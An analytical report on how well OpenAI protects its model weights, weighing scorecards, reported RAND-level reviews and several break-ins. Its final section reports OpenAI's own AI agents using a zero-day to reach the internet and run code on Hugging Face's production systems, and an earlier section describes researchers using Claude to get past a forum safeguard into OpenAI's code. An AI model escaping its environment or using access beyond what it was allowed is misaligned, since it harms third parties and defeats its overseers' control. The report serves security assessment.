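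The raters reply that their criteria cover only practices that companies should document publicly. Detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but the raters regard that as part of the purpose. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Their reply is a good defence of the ratings as a measure of accountability, but a weaker one if someone uses them to judge how hard a company's models would be to steal.

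The need for secrecy is a weak excuse for OpenAI's 5 per cent score on its security targets. An attacker learns very little from hearing that a company aims for SL3 or SL4, and Google DeepMind has published recommended levels of this kind. Secrecy is a better reason to withhold details of particular systems, though Amazon's three pages suggest that a company can publish quite a lot about those too.

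AI Lab Watch's zero is harder to interpret, because a company could prepare for SL5 without announcing it. But a company that wants credit for that work could at least publish its goal and a timetable.

The industry has its own argument against firm public commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI companies, says that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause development on its own. Stelling and colleagues agree that flexibility may be sensible while the field is new, but they object that outsiders can't hold a company to a commitment it is free to reinterpret, and that if several companies measure themselves against one another, all their standards could slip together.

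SaferAI's scoring rules already let a company keep the details of its security private. If a company scores higher for outside verification of its security measures than for describing and testing them, the verification score replaces the other one. A company could therefore publish almost nothing about its defences and still get full marks if it committed to a strong independent check. OpenAI scored 25 per cent for verification and 40 per cent for its descriptions and tests, so the rule did not raise its score.

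## What level do security reviews and experts give OpenAI?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were at or just below SL3, which is meant to stop ransomware gangs and dishonest employees, not state operations. Unlike the scorecards, which cover what the companies publish, this rating is about how well they protect their weights. But it comes from two anonymous people familiar with security reviews of the companies that outsiders cannot read, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

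### At SL3 or just below it?

RAND's scale has no half-levels. A company "just below" SL3, with most but not all of the SL3 measures, is strictly speaking still at SL2, which is designed to stop only a lone professional.

News accounts differ on this point. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, puts the companies at the third level or slightly below, as Faisal does. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below Level 3", which could mean any of the bottom three levels. Mehta also writes that existing safeguards may work against cybercriminals and other non-state attackers, which is a fair description of SL3. But a company just below SL3 might still have its weights stolen by a well-funded gang or an employee with access.

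How easily a company's weights could be stolen depends partly on which security measures it lacks. A company could fall short of SL3 because its security team is a few people too small, or because hundreds of researchers can read the weights directly. Only the second gap would make theft much easier.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3." Rosen added that SL3 itself is well below what a company needs against a state like China. Rosen is the only named source in the story who gives a level. This assessment supports the lower reading, but it may not be independent, because Rosen could have relied on the same reviews as the two anonymous sources.

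The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report, and Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch in 2025, commented on companies in general without giving OpenAI a level. Their comments are compatible with a company around SL2 or SL3.

### Who did the reviews?

Faisal, writing for the small technology news site Paktechstan, reports that Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Because RAND's name comes from this account of Anthropic's reply, its role is less certain than the rating, which several outlets repeat in nearly the same words.

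ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes the reviews as new and as carried out at the two companies. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's objection, unless ynet only means that the reviews were about the companies. "New" could also mean anything from weeks to months old. Anthropic's objection covers only its own systems, so RAND may have seen more of OpenAI's, or just as little.

Access matters a lot for this rating because most of what separates SL3 from SL2 is inside the company, such as how many people can copy the weights, whether staff can read them directly, and whether a second layer of defence would hold if the first failed. A reviewer without access can read published policies, interview current and former staff, and examine internet-facing systems, but might still miss a strong internal control or give credit for one that exists only on paper.

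Such a review is better at ruling out the higher levels. A company would struggle to assemble the separate storage, special hardware and large security team that SL4 requires without former staff, suppliers or cloud providers knowing. The claim that OpenAI is below SL4 is therefore much safer than any claim about whether it has reached SL3.

### How did the companies respond?

Anthropic's objection is reasonable as a point about method, but its own August 2026 risk report supports much of the rating. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote there that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. It treated sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws.

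The second exclusion puts Anthropic below SL4. The first may also put it below SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders. If Anthropic's "sophisticated insiders" include someone like RAND's disgruntled senior researcher, Anthropic has in effect said it does not fully meet SL3. Companies seldom exaggerate their own weaknesses, so its exclusions are stronger evidence about Anthropic than anything the anonymous sources said.

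Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar, which would cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. This statement is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because a competitor has little way of knowing what those companies do internally and looks better if everyone has the same problem. The reported reviews cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, so they do not show how either compares with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

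OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, but outsiders can infer very little from a day without a reply. OpenAI's published safety framework does not state how much security would be enough, so it contains no RAND level that a reviewer could compare with the reported one. The framework requires independent audits, and even the overall result of one, if OpenAI published it, would be better evidence than an outside review.

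### Could OpenAI do better?

Rosen told the Financial Times that the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access. RAND lists all three measures for its higher security levels. Mehta notes that these steps could slow the development of new models, which was also the main complaint RAND's experts had about the stricter measures. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

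Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the companies can do much more and "should frankly be required" to do it. She pointed to a mismatch between what they say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. This criticizes their effort but doesn't estimate their security level. A company could spend far more and still be at SL3 for some time, since some of the work for the highest levels may take years.

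The story came out two days after the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. According to Mehta, American officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. ynet reports that the authorities saw no immediate or widespread danger.

The discoveries probably change who attacks OpenAI, though they do not change its defences. RAND classes an operation partly by the priority a state gives it, and a state is more likely to give top priority to attacking a company that may hold a way to read other countries' secrets. The 2024 scale also does not cover the discoveries themselves. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model for years would barely slow the theft of a code-breaking method, which might take up a few pages.

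### The 2023 intrusion

The earliest known break-in at OpenAI happened around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology designs from an online forum where employees talked about their work. CryptoSlate, citing a July 2024 New York Times report, writes that the hacker did not reach any code or the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, which would mean the weights were not exposed.

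OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The hack stayed out of the news for more than a year, though former employee Leopold Aschenbrenner had alluded to it, according to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*.

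If the executives were right that the hacker did not work for a state, an attacker from one of RAND's two lowest classes got past OpenAI's outer defences, which reflects poorly on the company's general security in early 2023. The intrusion is much weaker evidence about the security of the weights, because the hacker never reached the systems that held them and may not have tried. If the executives were wrong, the intrusion would be weaker evidence that OpenAI's security was poor and stronger evidence that a state was already interested in the company. Law enforcement might have been able to check whether the hacker worked for a state.

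This is also the only known break-in at OpenAI that bears on how well it guarded GPT-4 when the model was new. The reviews reported in December 2026 cannot show what level of security GPT-4 had in 2023, because OpenAI has had more than three years to change its defences since then.

### The Hacktron break-in

OpenAI's code was less well protected in 2026 than the 2023 episode might have suggested. Three researchers from Hacktron AI, a small security firm, took control of OpenAI employees' accounts and showed they could get into the company's private code repository. The repository holds the core source code for all of OpenAI's AI systems, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). As proof, the researchers used one employee's account to propose a harmless change to the code, then stopped without examining the code itself.

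The Express Tribune and *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) date the start of the operation to 23 July 2026. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the same events in June. The public learned of the break-in on 18 September.

None of these accounts describes the researchers reaching model weights. Code repositories are poorly suited to files of several terabytes, so the weights were probably stored elsewhere. But the Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", and a real thief could have copied those. RAND's 2024 scale does not cover the theft of algorithmic secrets.

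The operation used few enough resources to belong near the bottom of RAND's scale. According to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, three professionals did it in "less than 72 hours", or at most nine person-days of work. RAND's second-lowest class of attacker allows a lone professional several weeks. The result therefore counts against any claim that OpenAI's staff accounts and source code were at SL2 in the summer of 2026.

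The weights may still have been better protected. Outside testers at an SL3 company start with an employee's login and the system's code, which is roughly where the Hacktron team stopped. SL3's limits on reading and copying the weights should hold even against someone who controls an employee's account, but the break-in did not test whether OpenAI had such limits.

The researchers reported the problem about three hours after getting into OpenAI's user forum, and OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours, according to Deutscher. It paid them $6,500 through its programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Such a programme is one of the measures RAND lists for SL2. It worked in this case, but it depends on intruders being willing to report what they find. The reward was also less than the $10,000 that RAND gave as the lowest price for a zero-day, and a criminal could probably have sold access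 to OpenAI's code for far more.

### How much did AI help the attackers?

The three researchers' first attempt, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on their own test system but failed against a safeguard on OpenAI's forum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way past the same safeguard, which OpenAI had not changed.

This is a problem for RAND's scale, which defines attackers by their people, time and money, and relies on expert opinion from 2024 about what they could do. If a small team with a commercial AI model can now do what only a larger team could do in 2024, a company could drop a level without weakening any of its defences. The reviewers who gave the December rating may have allowed for this or may have used the 2024 lists unchanged, and the two approaches could produce different ratings for a company so close to the boundary between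 levels.

One case is not enough to show how far the classes have moved. Trent argues that the headlines gave Claude too much credit, because people chose the target and the step from the forum to the company's code relied on a weakness in OpenAI's own sign-on system. A fix for the flaw in the forum software already existed, but it had not reached the version OpenAI's forum was running. Trent considers guarding against such failures a minimum for any competent security programme. If so, the break-in is evidence of an ordinary lapse, which a company can correct much faster than it can build the hardware for SL4.

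### Other incidents in 2026

Unlike the Hacktron researchers, the attackers who got into OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 were malicious. They got in through a broad campaign that spread through shared software packages, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. Employee devices are useful to a thief mainly because they can give access to passwords and internal systems. At SL2, RAND requires that weights stay on servers and never on laptops, which is meant to limit the damage from this kind of breach.

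In another incident, OpenAI's own AI agents used a zero-day in a software tool to reach the internet, then ran code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

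The incident bears on two of the defences that RAND relies on, although the agents were not trying to steal OpenAI's weights. Limiting how fast data can leave works only if the company has not overlooked any exits, and the agents found one it had. Slowing a thief down also helps only if someone notices in time. RAND's classes describe groups of people, and its insider is an employee. A company that runs capable agents on its own network must also guard against those agents as insiders, and background checks and a second person checking at the door will not stop them.
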